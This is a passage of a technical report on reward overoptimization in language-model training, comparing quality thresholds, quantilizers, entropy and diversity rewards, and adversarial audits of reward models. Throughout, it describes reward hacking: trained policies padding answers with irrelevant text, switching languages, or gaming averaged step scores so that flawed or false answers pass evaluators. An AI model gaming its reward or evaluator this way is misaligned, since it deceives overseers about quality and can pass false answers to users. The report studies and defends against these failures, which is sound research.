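This method and a version that required only a minimum average for each reward achieved the highest quality of the five methods tested. The minimum-only version let the intent score drift past its proxy point and ended with slightly lower quality. Ordinary training was also less stable than the constrained method when both ran for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered final quality, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. The method therefore needs some access to true quality, because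 one cannot tell from the reward model's score alone where true quality starts to fall. To reduce computation, Moskovitz et al. also adjusted the targets during a single run, with periodic checks of true quality.

These results are good evidence for stopping at a moderate average score, but much weaker evidence for exploring widely above it. The method, like ordinary RLHF and unlike QEMPO, keeps the policy as close to the reference policy as the targets allow. The experiment measured variety and closeness to human wording, not whether the replies were safe or honest.

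### A limit on harm from the reference policy

Another argument for thresholds does not depend on knowing the proxy point. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction. For a language model, the trusted distribution is the reference policy and the top fraction is the accepted set.

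Let q be the probability that an answer from the reference policy passes the threshold. The quantilizer keeps the passing answers in their original proportions:

π_q(y) = π_ref(y)/q if y passes, and 0 otherwise.

Now let h(y) be the harm done by answer y, which is zero or positive. The expected harm is

Σ over passing answers of π_ref(y) h(y)/q ≤ (1/q) · Σ over all answers of π_ref(y) h(y).

The inequality holds because including the failing answers can only add harm. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. Since every passing answer becomes 1/q times as likely, the KL divergence is ln(1/q).

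Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and a tenth of its answers pass the threshold. The quantilizer then gives a harmful answer at most once in 1,000 times, even if every harmful answer passes. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If harmful answers pass only as often as other answers, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. A policy that maximises the score has no such limit, because it may give a harmful answer every time if that answer scores highest. A stricter threshold weakens the quantilizer's guarantee: if only 1% of answers pass, the limit rises to 1 in 100.

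Developers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing answers from the reference policy, discarding those that fail and training the model to imitate the rest. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that an exact version of this procedure never lowers the rate of success, as long as success is defined correctly. But the procedure may barely change the policy. If a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises overall success from 50% to only 50.005%.

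The limit is most useful for rare and serious faults. If the reference policy is dishonest in 5% of its answers, q = 0.1 guarantees only that the new policy is dishonest in no more than half of its answers. If the reference policy's rate is 20%, it guarantees nothing. *When to use quantilization* states the assumption that people may forget to penalise some mistakes but should not forget those they often make themselves. This assumption does not hold for honesty if the language model often repeats popular misconceptions.

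MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer makes any single choice at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but these factors multiply when harm depends on several choices together. With q = 0.1 for each of five answers in a conversation, a harmful sequence can become up to 100,000 times as likely.

### Thresholds that are too high

A very strict threshold can also favour options that are usually worse but occasionally do extremely well. Russo illustrates this with 100 options that give random rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 and tend to give rewards close to 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9, and its rewards stay near that value. The model starts by choosing all 100 equally often, then imitates the choices whose rewards passed a threshold.

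The table gives the chance of passing for the good option and for a typical volatile one, calculated from Russo's reward distributions.

| Threshold | Good option passes | Volatile option passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 92% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% |

With a threshold of 0.80, imitating successes makes the good option about three times as likely as it was. With a threshold of 0.99, it makes the good option less likely than it was, because the volatile options produce nearly all the successes. Russo finds that moderately high thresholds can beat training on the full reward because they separate good options from mediocre ones more sharply. He also finds that this gain shrinks and turns negative if the threshold rises too far.

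In a language model, the choice could be the opening of an answer, and the reward the quality of the finished text. An extreme threshold would favour a bold opening that usually leads to a poor answer but sometimes to a brilliant one. It could also favour openings that lead to unusually large errors in the reward model's score. Russo's example doesn't involve a language model, so how often this happens in practice is unknown. But the example suggests that moderate thresholds, rather than extreme ones, have the protective effect, and they also give a smaller 1/q.

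### Reward errors that stay harmless

An accepted set may contain many bad answers that the starting model almost never gives. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse when errors in the reward affect policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In their model, an answer's direct effect on its own probability is proportional to

π(y) · (r(y) − average r).

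An answer that scores above the policy's current average becomes more likely, but very slowly if it is rare. Shang and colleagues use this fact to divide reward errors into three groups.

- Harmful errors overrate bad answers that the policy gives often enough to learn from. Even when such an answer does not score highest, it can attract probability and delay progress towards better ones.
- Benign errors have almost no effect. They include wrong scores for answers that the policy rarely gives, and for poor answers that still score below the policy's starting average.
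- Beneficial errors underrate mediocre answers. If these are more common than the best answers at the start, accurate scores can trap the policy among them for a long time.

A policy trained on the flawed reward provably stays close to one trained on the true reward throughout training if the answers with wrong scores were improbable enough at the start. This requirement becomes much stricter as training goes on. Suppose that the rewards are wrong by at most 1, the features that represent the answers have length at most 1, and the two policies may differ by at most one percentage point in the probability of any set of answers. The proof then requires the affected answers to have had a total starting probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below one in 20 billion for two units. These are sufficient conditions, so errors may stay harmless for longer than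 the proof guarantees.

The proof also assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Within those limits, it applies to a reward that depends only on whether an answer passes, which supports the claim that many blind spots would stay unused under a plain threshold. It does not cover a reward for entropy or diversity, which gives higher reward to unusual answers. A threshold can also make harmful errors more persistent. When training maximises the score, a mediocre false answer stops gaining probability once the policy's average score rises above its own. A reward that treats all passing answers alike removes this pressure against false answers that pass.

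### When the policy does not keep the reference proportions

The main objection to the quantilizer argument is that training for variety breaks its central assumption. The 1/q limit holds only if passing answers keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. Entropy maximisation flattens those proportions, and diversity rewards push the policy away from them.

Suppose again that the reference policy gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000, that all harmful answers pass the threshold, and that q is 0.1. The accepted set contains 100 equally common sound answers and 1,000 equally rare harmful ones. The table ignores score differences within the accepted set.

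| How the policy spreads over the accepted set | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Keeps the reference proportions | 0.1% |
| Flattens them with an exponent of 0.71, as in QEMPO-KL | 1.4% |
| Gives every accepted answer equally often | 91% |

Every row uses the same threshold and reward model, so the results differ only because of how far each policy keeps the harmful answers rare. The example is deliberately unfavourable, and spreading probability evenly over the accepted answers would be safe if few of them were harmful. But that safety would come from the reward model, whereas the quantilizer's limit holds however bad the reward model is.

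Defenders of the threshold can reply that developers may keep a KL term alongside the diversity reward. This helps, but a limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on the probability of each answer. Russo shows that a fixed KL limit lets a rare answer become far more common than a fixed limit on χ² divergence does. The χ² divergence also measures distance from the reference policy, but it penalises large increases in rare answers much more heavily. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.30 and a χ² divergence of 9. If either value is used as a limit, other policies within it can do far more harm than the quantilizer does, as the table shows for harmful answers that started at 1 in 10,000.

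| What the limit applies to | Highest possible rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Each answer at most 10 times as likely as before | 0.1% |
| χ² divergence of at most 9 | 3.0% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.30 | 32% |

A policy would reach 32% only if the training reward strongly favoured the harmful answers. A diversity reward might favour them that strongly if they differed greatly from the common answers and from one another.

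A more useful guarantee remains if the extra reward is small. Suppose that only passing answers are allowed, that the KL penalty has weight β, and that the diversity reward of a passing answer lies between 0 and D. Treating these rewards as fixed, the optimal policy multiplies each passing answer's reference probability by a factor between 1 and e^(D/β) before rescaling. Its expected harm is then at most

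(e^(D/β)/q) times the reference policy's expected harm.

With no diversity reward, D is zero and the limit is the same as the quantilizer's. In the running example, the limit is 0.27% if D equals β and about 15% if D is five times β. If D is seven times β, the limit is above 100% and therefore guarantees nothing.

The methods that produce the most variety are far from the useful range. MoDA's diversity reward can reach 100, so β would need to be at least 20 to keep the limit at 15%, but MoDA uses only a small KL penalty. QEMPO, except in its KL variant, has no reference policy, so it has no such limit. For these methods, the threshold still removes some of the pressure towards extreme scores, but their safety depends on how many bad answers the reward model accepts and how strongly training favours them.

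## The view that spreading out exploits the reward model's errors

A reward for variety may favour bad answers, because a flaw that the reward model doesn't penalise is an easy way for an answer to be different. On this view, diversity training pushes the model towards flawed answers that still score above the quality threshold. The evidence is one experiment on entropy, several failures that researchers ran into while developing diversity methods, and a related study of artificial strings. None of this work measured safety or honesty directly.

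### Why an unpenalised flaw pays

Once an answer passes a quality gate, a better score adds little to its reward. In MoDA, the gated method from *Forty Shades of Blue*, a flaw that leaves an answer above the threshold lowers its reward by at most μ, while the diversity reward can reach 100.

GRPO, the training algorithm that MoDA uses, can amplify small differences. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five of six answers are sound and each lies 0.05 from the nearest other answer, while the sixth has a stray paragraph that puts it 0.15 away. If all six get the same quality reward, the diversity rewards are 5 for each sound answer and 15 for the flawed one. GRPO turns these into about −0.4 and +2.0, so training makes the flawed answer more likely and the sound ones less likely. Because GRPO divides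 by the standard deviation, the result would be the same if the flawed answer were only 0.06 away.

This advantage disappears if all six answers acquire the same stray paragraph, because they are then close together again. It lasts if the flaw can take many forms, as irrelevant text easily can and falsehoods may. A factual question often has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so a policy rewarded for giving six different answers can vary the wording, add material or give false answers.

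An example in *Forty Shades of Blue* suggests how this could happen. The prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA named it once and *The Great Gatsby* once, but its other four answers were recent novels with "night" in the title. These may be good books, but there is less reason to think they often appear in such lists. The paper presents the example as a success, and someone who wanted reading suggestions would probably agree.

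### Entropy in place of the KL penalty

The main experiment comes from Çağatan and Akgün, who replaced RLHF's KL penalty with a reward for entropy. Apart from an adjustment for length, the solution to their objective has the same form as in QEMPO, the entropy method from Pan and colleagues. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they trained against a learned reward model.

They fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference summaries, and the share of comparisons that a model won (its win rate) stood in for true quality. The two training rewards were

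r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) with the KL penalty, and

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · ln π(y) with the entropy bonus,

where |y| is the length of the summary in tokens, the word pieces that a language model produces. Without the division by length, the policy could increase its bonus just by writing more. The researchers set β to 0.05 for the KL penalty and tried six values between 0.01 and 0.5 for the entropy bonus. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

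| Model size | KL penalty, rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | stable | overoptimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.8B | stable | overoptimized | overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9B | stable | overoptimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ |

With the entropy bonus, none of the six values of β raised the 2.8B model's win rate above its level before this training, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one at which the KL penalty worked. The 1B model improved at the lower rate, but it improved about as much without the bonus. Across the runs, the entropy bonus fell when training was stable and rose when the policy overoptimized, which is the opposite of what one would expect if entropy protected against overoptimization.

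Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of any pull back towards the reference policy. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away, which counteracts the drift, whereas the entropy bonus grows whenever the policy's answers become less probable, whatever those answers are. In the entropy runs, the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy kept increasing, even in runs that looked healthy early on. The 2.8B model still overoptimized when the researchers cut the clipping range, which limits how much one update can change the policy, from its usual 0.2 to 0.0001.

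They also reversed the sign of the bonus so that training penalised entropy. With the 1B model, this prevented overoptimization at the higher learning rate when β was 0.05 or 0.1, and at β = 0.05 the win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. This suggests that rewarding entropy contributed to the original failure. With the 2.8B model, however, penalising entropy didn't produce a stable improvement at any value of β either.

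### Whether entropy caused the collapse

The runs with an entropy bonus also had no reference policy, so the experiment changed two things at once. The 2.8B model overoptimized even with β = 0.01, and the missing reference policy was probably the main cause because the bonus was so small. If the probability of every token in a summary falls from 0.5 to 0.1, −ln π(y)/|y| rises from 0.69 to 2.30. With β = 0.01, that adds only 0.016 to the reward, whereas normalised scores typically differ by about 1.

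The bonus was also too weak to spread a policy over merely good answers. For summaries of 50 tokens, the exact optimum with β = 0.5, the largest value tested, makes a summary e^100 times as likely as one that scores a point lower. With the KL penalty, the factor is e^20 multiplied by the ratio of the two summaries' probabilities under the reference policy. The optimum for every entropy run therefore maximises the score harder than the optimum for the KL runs. The experiment is good evidence that training without a reference policy is fragile, but much weaker evidence about training that stops rewarding score above a threshold, because defenders of thresholds would also expect hard maximisation to fail.

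Combining the entropy bonus with a KL penalty or a quality gate would have separated these explanations, but no run did so. The researchers tried more than 40 configurations but ran each only once, so chance may explain why the 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. They call their evidence about the cause correlational. They tried to include Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations but dropped it because they could not reproduce standard DPO results on it. Earlier RLHF research, which they cite, found invented information among the effects of overoptimization, but a win rate doesn't distinguish invented information from other faults.

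Entropy training is less fragile when the policy learns from fixed examples than when it learns from its own new answers, which give it more opportunities to find errors in the reward model. Çağatan and Akgün prove that SimPO, a popular method that trains on preference pairs without a reference policy, is based on the same entropy objective. SimPO also divides by length and requires a margin between the preferred and rejected answers. It often works well, although in their tests with the 1B model it overoptimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and needed a lower one. QEMPO's main experiments used a very similar loss on fixed pairs, with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less, which may be why Pan and colleagues report no collapse there.

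### Failures in the diversity methods' own training

Pan and colleagues did see training collapse when they used QEMPO for reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. Entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. The policy gave ten answers to each question, and a checker marked each one right or wrong. When all ten were wrong, they received the same reward, so only the entropy term changed the policy. That term spread probability over more wrong answers. Training became stable when the researchers rewarded entropy only on correct answers.

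This failure shows the need for a gate, but it did not involve a blind spot, because the checker detected the decline. A similar decline can occur among accepted answers, where it may go undetected. If all six of MoDA's answers to a prompt score far above the threshold, their quality rewards are almost equal, and the diversity reward determines most of the update. Training then does little to discourage a flaw that leaves the score well above the threshold.

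Chen and colleagues found a clearer case of exploitation with DQO, which rewards the variety of a whole group of answers. They first used it to train a policy on school mathematics, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The policy learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which increased variety without lowering the reward for the answer. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then continued with a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

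The researchers tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the prompt. The policy then added text only superficially related to the prompt. For example, after correctly calculating that a man's lunches and breaks took five hours, it added a made-up problem about how long he walked his dog. The behaviour disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response. Chen and colleagues give examples but don't report how common the behaviour was before the change.

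A reward model that reads the full text can prevent this kind of exploit only if it penalises the flaw and the diversity reward does not outweigh the penalty. In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the reward model but reduced a constant that limits the influence of the diversity term. The average score on instruction-following fell from 6.56 to 3.44, while variety rose steeply. The reward model's scores reflected the decline, but DQO has no gate to prevent it during training.

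MoDA had both a reward model and a gate but still needed a separate penalty for mixing languages. The abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue* says the gate prevents language switching, but the results section reports that without the penalty, language switching sometimes lowers quality. An answer earns a diversity reward only if it passes the gate, so the reward model must have scored some mixed-language answers high enough to pass. Switching languages probably increased the diversity reward because the embedding model was trained mainly on English and may place the same idea in two languages far apart.

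The penalty's weight also had to be adjusted for different models. It was 0.1 for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but GLM-4-9B mixed languages so badly that the researchers raised it. Their description of the training gives the higher weight as 100, while their list of settings gives it as 10. They do not report how much quality fell without the penalty for any of the models.

GLM-4-9B also began its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7 after training. Removing the preambles raised the score to 3.3, so they explain about 40% of the drop. The researchers attribute the preambles to the reward model, which favours long answers, so training for a higher reward-model score may have contributed as much as the diversity reward.

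The variety results for GLM-4-9B on the same test are also suspicious. Average embedding distance, the kind of variety that MoDA rewards, rose from 0.408 to 0.521. But a separate classifier, which judges whether two answers differ in substance, scored the trained model's variety lower than the original's (0.502 against 0.544). Some of the gain in distance therefore probably came from superficial differences. Similarly, for Llama-3.1-8B on HypoBench, a test of proposing hypotheses, distance rose from 0.207 to 0.324 while the classifier's score fell from 0.469 to 0.410. Both measures rose for Qwen3-8B on NoveltyBench.

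### Crowding beside a penalised region

Samplers can also concentrate their outputs near the edge of a region that the reward penalises. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026) studied this in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward, and QEMPO's solution has a similar form. The objects were the 65,536 eight-letter strings that can be made from a four-letter alphabet. In the hardest case, 92% of the strings had the same tiny reward.

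When the sampler learned only from its own output, 5 of 12 runs ended with almost all the probability on a single penalised string. Adding training examples from any other source prevented this. One such source was contrastive replay, which reuses strings the sampler has already produced. With contrastive replay, 95% of samples were one letter away from a penalised string, compared with 68% when half of each training batch was chosen at random from all strings.

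The researchers propose a warning signal that developers can monitor without listing every possible object. Training is going wrong if the share of samples beside the penalised region keeps rising while coverage of the good objects stops improving. For a language model with a quality gate, a comparable signal would be that the share of answers just above the threshold grows but the number of distinct meanings does not.

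The study gives only weak support to the view that variety exploits errors. Its reward was exact, so the strings beside the penalised region were not errors that the reward had missed. Each string also has 24 neighbours that differ by one letter, and 92% of all strings were penalised, so most good strings probably have at least one penalised neighbour. A high share of samples beside the penalised region is therefore unsurprising. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner limit their finding to rewards that are completely flat over a large region. A gated reward is flat in this way only if it ignores score differences on each side of the threshold, and MoDA's reward does not ignore them.

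Another of their results counts against the view. When half of each batch was chosen at random, 99.7% of the good strings came up during training, but the trained sampler would find only 52% of them in a fixed number of draws. When high-reward samples were replayed, just 38.5% of the good strings came up during training, but the trained sampler would find 73%. So encountering a string during training is not enough to make the sampler produce it later. The same may be true of a bad answer that turns up while a language model explores.

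### From odd text to false or unsafe text

The failures in QEMPO, DQO and MoDA were wrong sums, irrelevant text, and problems with language and form. Wrong sums are not dishonest in the usual sense, and the checker caught them. The other failures show that training with a diversity reward can produce flawed outputs that the evaluator accepts, but extending this to safety and honesty is an inference.

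Supporters of the inference argue that researchers fixed these failures because they were easy to see. Anyone reading the output would notice a sudden change of language or a puzzle about powers of five after a question about coins. A fluent false claim is harder to notice, so developers may not know that they need a penalty for it. Researchers also added the penalties and better gates only after training had exposed the flaws, and the similarity test for DQO only replaced one kind of irrelevant text with another. Supporters therefore see the visible failures as a sample of a larger number, biased towards those that are easiest to catch.

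Opponents of this view draw the opposite conclusion from the same cases. Most of the failures had an identifiable cause and a simple remedy, and the finished version of MoDA was more accurate on general tests than the model it started from. They argue that diversity training needs a reward model that scores the whole answer, a gate and a few extra penalties, much as ordinary RLHF needs a KL penalty. The weakness of their argument is that general accuracy may hide rare but serious faults.

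How a method measures variety also affects which flaws it rewards. A true explanation of how to cook pasta at altitude and a false one share their subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be very close. If the distance is 0.02, MoDA's diversity reward is 2, compared with 15 for a stray paragraph that moves the answer 0.15 away. Embedding distance therefore rewards conspicuous oddities more than subtle falsehoods. It protects less against falsehoods that change what the answer is about, such as an invented source or a different diagnosis. Entropy doesn't protect against even subtle falsehoods, because it treats any two distinct strings as different, however similar they are.

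The number of answers sampled in training also matters. MoDA's main run went through 10,000 prompts four times and drew six answers each time, for 24 answers per prompt and 240,000 in total. If the model gives a particular false answer to one prompt 1% of the time, that answer has about a 21% chance of appearing at least once in the 24 samples. But a habit that can occur on any prompt would appear about 24 times in the whole run even if only one answer in 10,000 showed it. Diversity training is therefore better at finding general habits, such as switching languages, than isolated falsehoods.

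Some dishonest behaviour is also habitual. A model can invent references or overstate its confidence on almost any subject, and invented references differ from one answer to the next. If the reward model accepts invented references, they share the features that made irrelevant text score well under DQO. This is the most plausible way for the failures researchers have seen to lead to the ones they fear, but none of these experiments tested it.

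*Forty Shades of Blue* itself warns that MoDA could produce answers that are more varied but misleading, unsafe or unsupported, especially in medicine and law. The researchers regard the ordinary mode, in which the model gives a single answer without a role line, as a partial safeguard. For the varied mode, they suggest adding verification, retrieval of outside information or field-specific safeguards.

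## The view that exploration is a way to find and repair errors

Researchers discovered the flaws in DQO and MoDA by accident and then fixed them. Developers could look for such flaws on purpose. They would let an experimental policy explore the accepted set, label the bad answers it gives, retrain the reward model on them, and only then train the model they plan to release. A blind spot found this way harms no users. The case for this approach depends on whether developers find the failures that matter and whether repairing them leaves fewer errors overall.

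Failures are unusually efficient training data. When a reward model trains on a pair of answers, the pull on the gap between their scores is 1 − P, where P is the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives the judge's pick. In the pasta example, the curt true answer scored 0.9 and the polished false one 1.6. If a judge prefers the true answer, P is σ(−0.7), or 0.33, and the pull is 0.67. A pair that the reward model already orders correctly with a gap of 3 has a pull of only 0.05. The failure has about 14 times as much pull, so a few failures can noticeably change a reward model.

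### Searching for overrated answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for failures with a training reward that works much like a quality gate. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy on

r₁(y) − λ · r₂(y) if r₁(y) > T, and r₁(y) − C otherwise.

Here r₁ is the reward model under test, r₂ is a second reward model, and T is the average score of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The constant C is large enough that a failing answer always gets a lower reward than a passing one. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the tested model and −3 on the second gets a reward of 31, while an answer that scores 3 on the tested model and 2 on the second gets −17. Once an answer passes the threshold, disagreement between the two models matters far more than a high score on the tested model, just as distance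 from sibling answers does in MoDA.

Human judges compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the reward model gave a higher score to the answer the judges considered worse.

| Reward model under test | Adv-RM | Ordinary training continued for too long |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
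| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation.

A further test used a fixed gold reward model in place of human judgement. A search succeeded only if it found an answer that the tested model scored above average and the gold model scored in the bottom 5%. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and all of the new ones, while ordinary training run for too long succeeded on 3% and 1% respectively. The set of outputs above a quality threshold can therefore include terrible answers that a score-maximising policy rarely gives.

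This result also supports the view that spreading out exploits errors, since it shows that such answers can be found. But Adv-RM used a second reward model to steer it towards bad answers, whereas a diversity reward favours unusual answers whether they are good or bad. The examples Bukharin and colleagues describe are also plainly poor answers, not persuasive falsehoods or dangerous advice.

### Keeping the worst failure in each region

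Adv-RM tends to find many versions of the same flaw. Bukharin and colleagues got the best results by adding about 1,000 of its answers to the reward model's training data. Adding more made the final policy worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety among the failures. Quality-diversity search addresses this problem by keeping good examples of many kinds.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known version, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid. For example, someone designing robots could measure performance by speed and use height and weight as the axes of the grid.

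1. Generate some random designs and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a small change to its design.
3. Measure the new design's features and performance.
4. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse design, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.

The resulting archive holds the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. In an audit, performance is the severity of a failure, so the archive holds the worst failure found in each region. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because there is nothing to find there or because the search missed it. When *Manifold of Failure* (2026) applied MAP-Elites to the chatbot Llama-3-8B, the search covered 63% of a grid of behaviours, compared with 5% for random search and 61% for the best rival method.

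Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They started from correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied five kinds of edit at five strengths, which gave a grid of 25 cells. One kind of edit added confident checking steps around a wrong result, and another repeated the wrong result several times. A program confirmed that each edited solution ended in a wrong answer. They counted an edit as an exploit if it raised the score despite the wrong answer.

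The outcome depended on how the step scores were combined. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 exploits across 107 problems when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and the largest gain was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the solution's score was its lowest step score, the search found one exploit.

The algebra explains the difference. If a solution has k steps with average score r̄, adding m steps with average score ū changes its average by

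m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.80. Someone replaces the last step with a wrong answer that scores 0.5 and adds four harmless checking steps that score 0.95 each. The average rises to 0.85, but the minimum falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum, although rewriting the weakest step can.

A control experiment showed that the padding did not need to be deceptive. Shihab and Afrin replaced the misleading edits with mechanical ones that also made the final answer wrong. All 47 exploits they found came from adding empty filler or restating the goal, and none came from edits that only corrupted the reasoning. The main discovery was therefore a weakness in averaging, and it is little evidence of whether the model rewards well-argued falsehoods.

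The minimum was less protective on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. The search found 41 exploits with the average and 19 with the minimum, though the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020. A second model, from RLHFlow, had hundreds of exploits under both rules, but none gained more than 0.005. The number of failures in an archive can therefore mislead developers unless they also look at how serious the failures are.

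An audit for training above a threshold would need a broader definition of failure. Shihab and Afrin count only errors that raise the score, so they would leave out the false pasta answer, which passes with 1.6 although the equally polished true answer scores 2.1. To find such answers, the archive should keep the most harmful accepted answer in each cell, whatever its exact score. The grid's features should include answer style as well as the question. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that changing an answer's style exposed more frequent and more serious weaknesses in reward models than changing the prompt, so a grid that varies only the questions would probably miss many of them.

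### What coverage can guarantee

An archive that covers nearly every cell may look like proof of safety, but Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cells covered cannot limit the worst remaining failure. Let ρ be the share of cells that developers have repaired, and suppose that no exploit in those cells now gains more than ε. Let W be the largest gain still possible in any other cell, including any increase that the repair itself caused there. Then

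average of the cells' worst gains ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)W, and

share of cells with a gain above ε ≤ 1 − ρ.

Both limits improve as coverage grows. But the worst gain anywhere is limited only by the larger of ε and W, and W can stay at its original value until developers repair the last cell. For example, if 100 cells all start equally bad, repairing 99 of them leaves the worst case unchanged.

The researchers illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance, the highest being 1. They ran MAP-Elites, then simulated a repair that reduced the severity of every visited cell to about 0.017. The last column applies the formula for the average to their results.

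| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 55% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 82% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 96% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the average severity is at most 0.04, but the worst cell still has a severity of 0.62. Increasing coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst cell's severity.

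The limit on the average also holds if each cell is weighted by how often the policy's answers fall in it. Coverage is therefore fairly informative about a policy that spreads its answers across all the regions. It is less informative about a policy that maximises the score, because that policy may concentrate on the one cell that the audit missed.

To limit the worst case, developers need to know how far any possible failure lies from one they have checked. Suppose there is a distance between failures, and that moving a distance d changes the gain by at most L · d. This is the smoothness condition. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible failure to the nearest one in the audit. If no audited failure gains more than ε after repair, then

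worst gain ≤ ε + L · r.

Shihab and Afrin put measured values into this formula for the Qwen model, with ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46. Auditing either the worst five cells or the worst 20 gave a limit of 0.48, because at least one kind of edit remained unchecked at a distance of 1. The limit dropped to 0.02 only when the audit included all 25 cells. Shihab and Afrin present these numbers as an illustration, not a guarantee, because L was only the largest value they observed and the grid does not cover all possible text.

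The smoothness condition is hard to meet for honesty. The statements "water boils cooler at altitude" and "water boils hotter at altitude" may have embeddings only 0.02 apart, although the first is true and the second false. If harm jumps from 0 to 1 over that distance, L is at least 50. Keeping L · r below 0.1 would then require every possible answer to lie within 0.002 of one the developers had checked. A different measure of distance might separate true statements from false ones, but building it would require much of the information missing from the reward model.

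### What repair achieves

Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen model on exploits from 53 problems and ran a new search on 54 others. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 0.148 (eight problems) to between 0.037 and 0.074 (two to four problems). The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst remaining exploits were still more than half as strong as before.

This improvement came from adversarial fine-tuning, meaning training on failures that a search had found, and not from the variety of the archive. Training on random edits, on the results of trying every cell, or on only the strongest exploits worked at least as well, and in each case two problems still had an exploit. Training on clean examples alone changed nothing.

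MAP-Elites also found exploits in fewer cells (40%) than trying every kind of edit did (48%), though a search that pursued only the largest gain found them in 12%. This fits Mouret and Clune's remark that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when one can search the grid directly, which was easy here with 25 cells and 45 attempts per problem. Variety also had little chance to help with repair, because all 20 exploits in the archive's training set came from the same kind of padding. A larger grid with several real weaknesses would be a fairer test.

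Bukharin and colleagues repaired reward models by pairing each bad answer with an above-average answer from the starting policy, which they labelled as preferred. They added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

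Protecting the reward model against gibberish and missing punctuation evidently did not make it better at recognising unsafe answers. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy was 85.4% with ordinary training and 85.1% with Adv-RM.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) is closer to this report's question because it repairs reward models on two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless conversations and PKU BeaverTails. Its method, REFORM, searches for two classes of failure.

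- False negatives are answers of the preferred kind, such as clumsy or misspelled refusals, that get too low a score.
- False positives are answers of the rejected kind that get too high a score, which makes them blind spots if they pass the threshold.

REFORM looks for false negatives by taking a policy aligned with the preference data and steering its wording towards low scores. It looks for false positives by taking a policy trained on reversed preferences and steering it towards high scores. REFORM found many more false negatives than either random edits or prompts based on a list of likely flaws. It had no such advantage for false positives, which the simpler methods also found.

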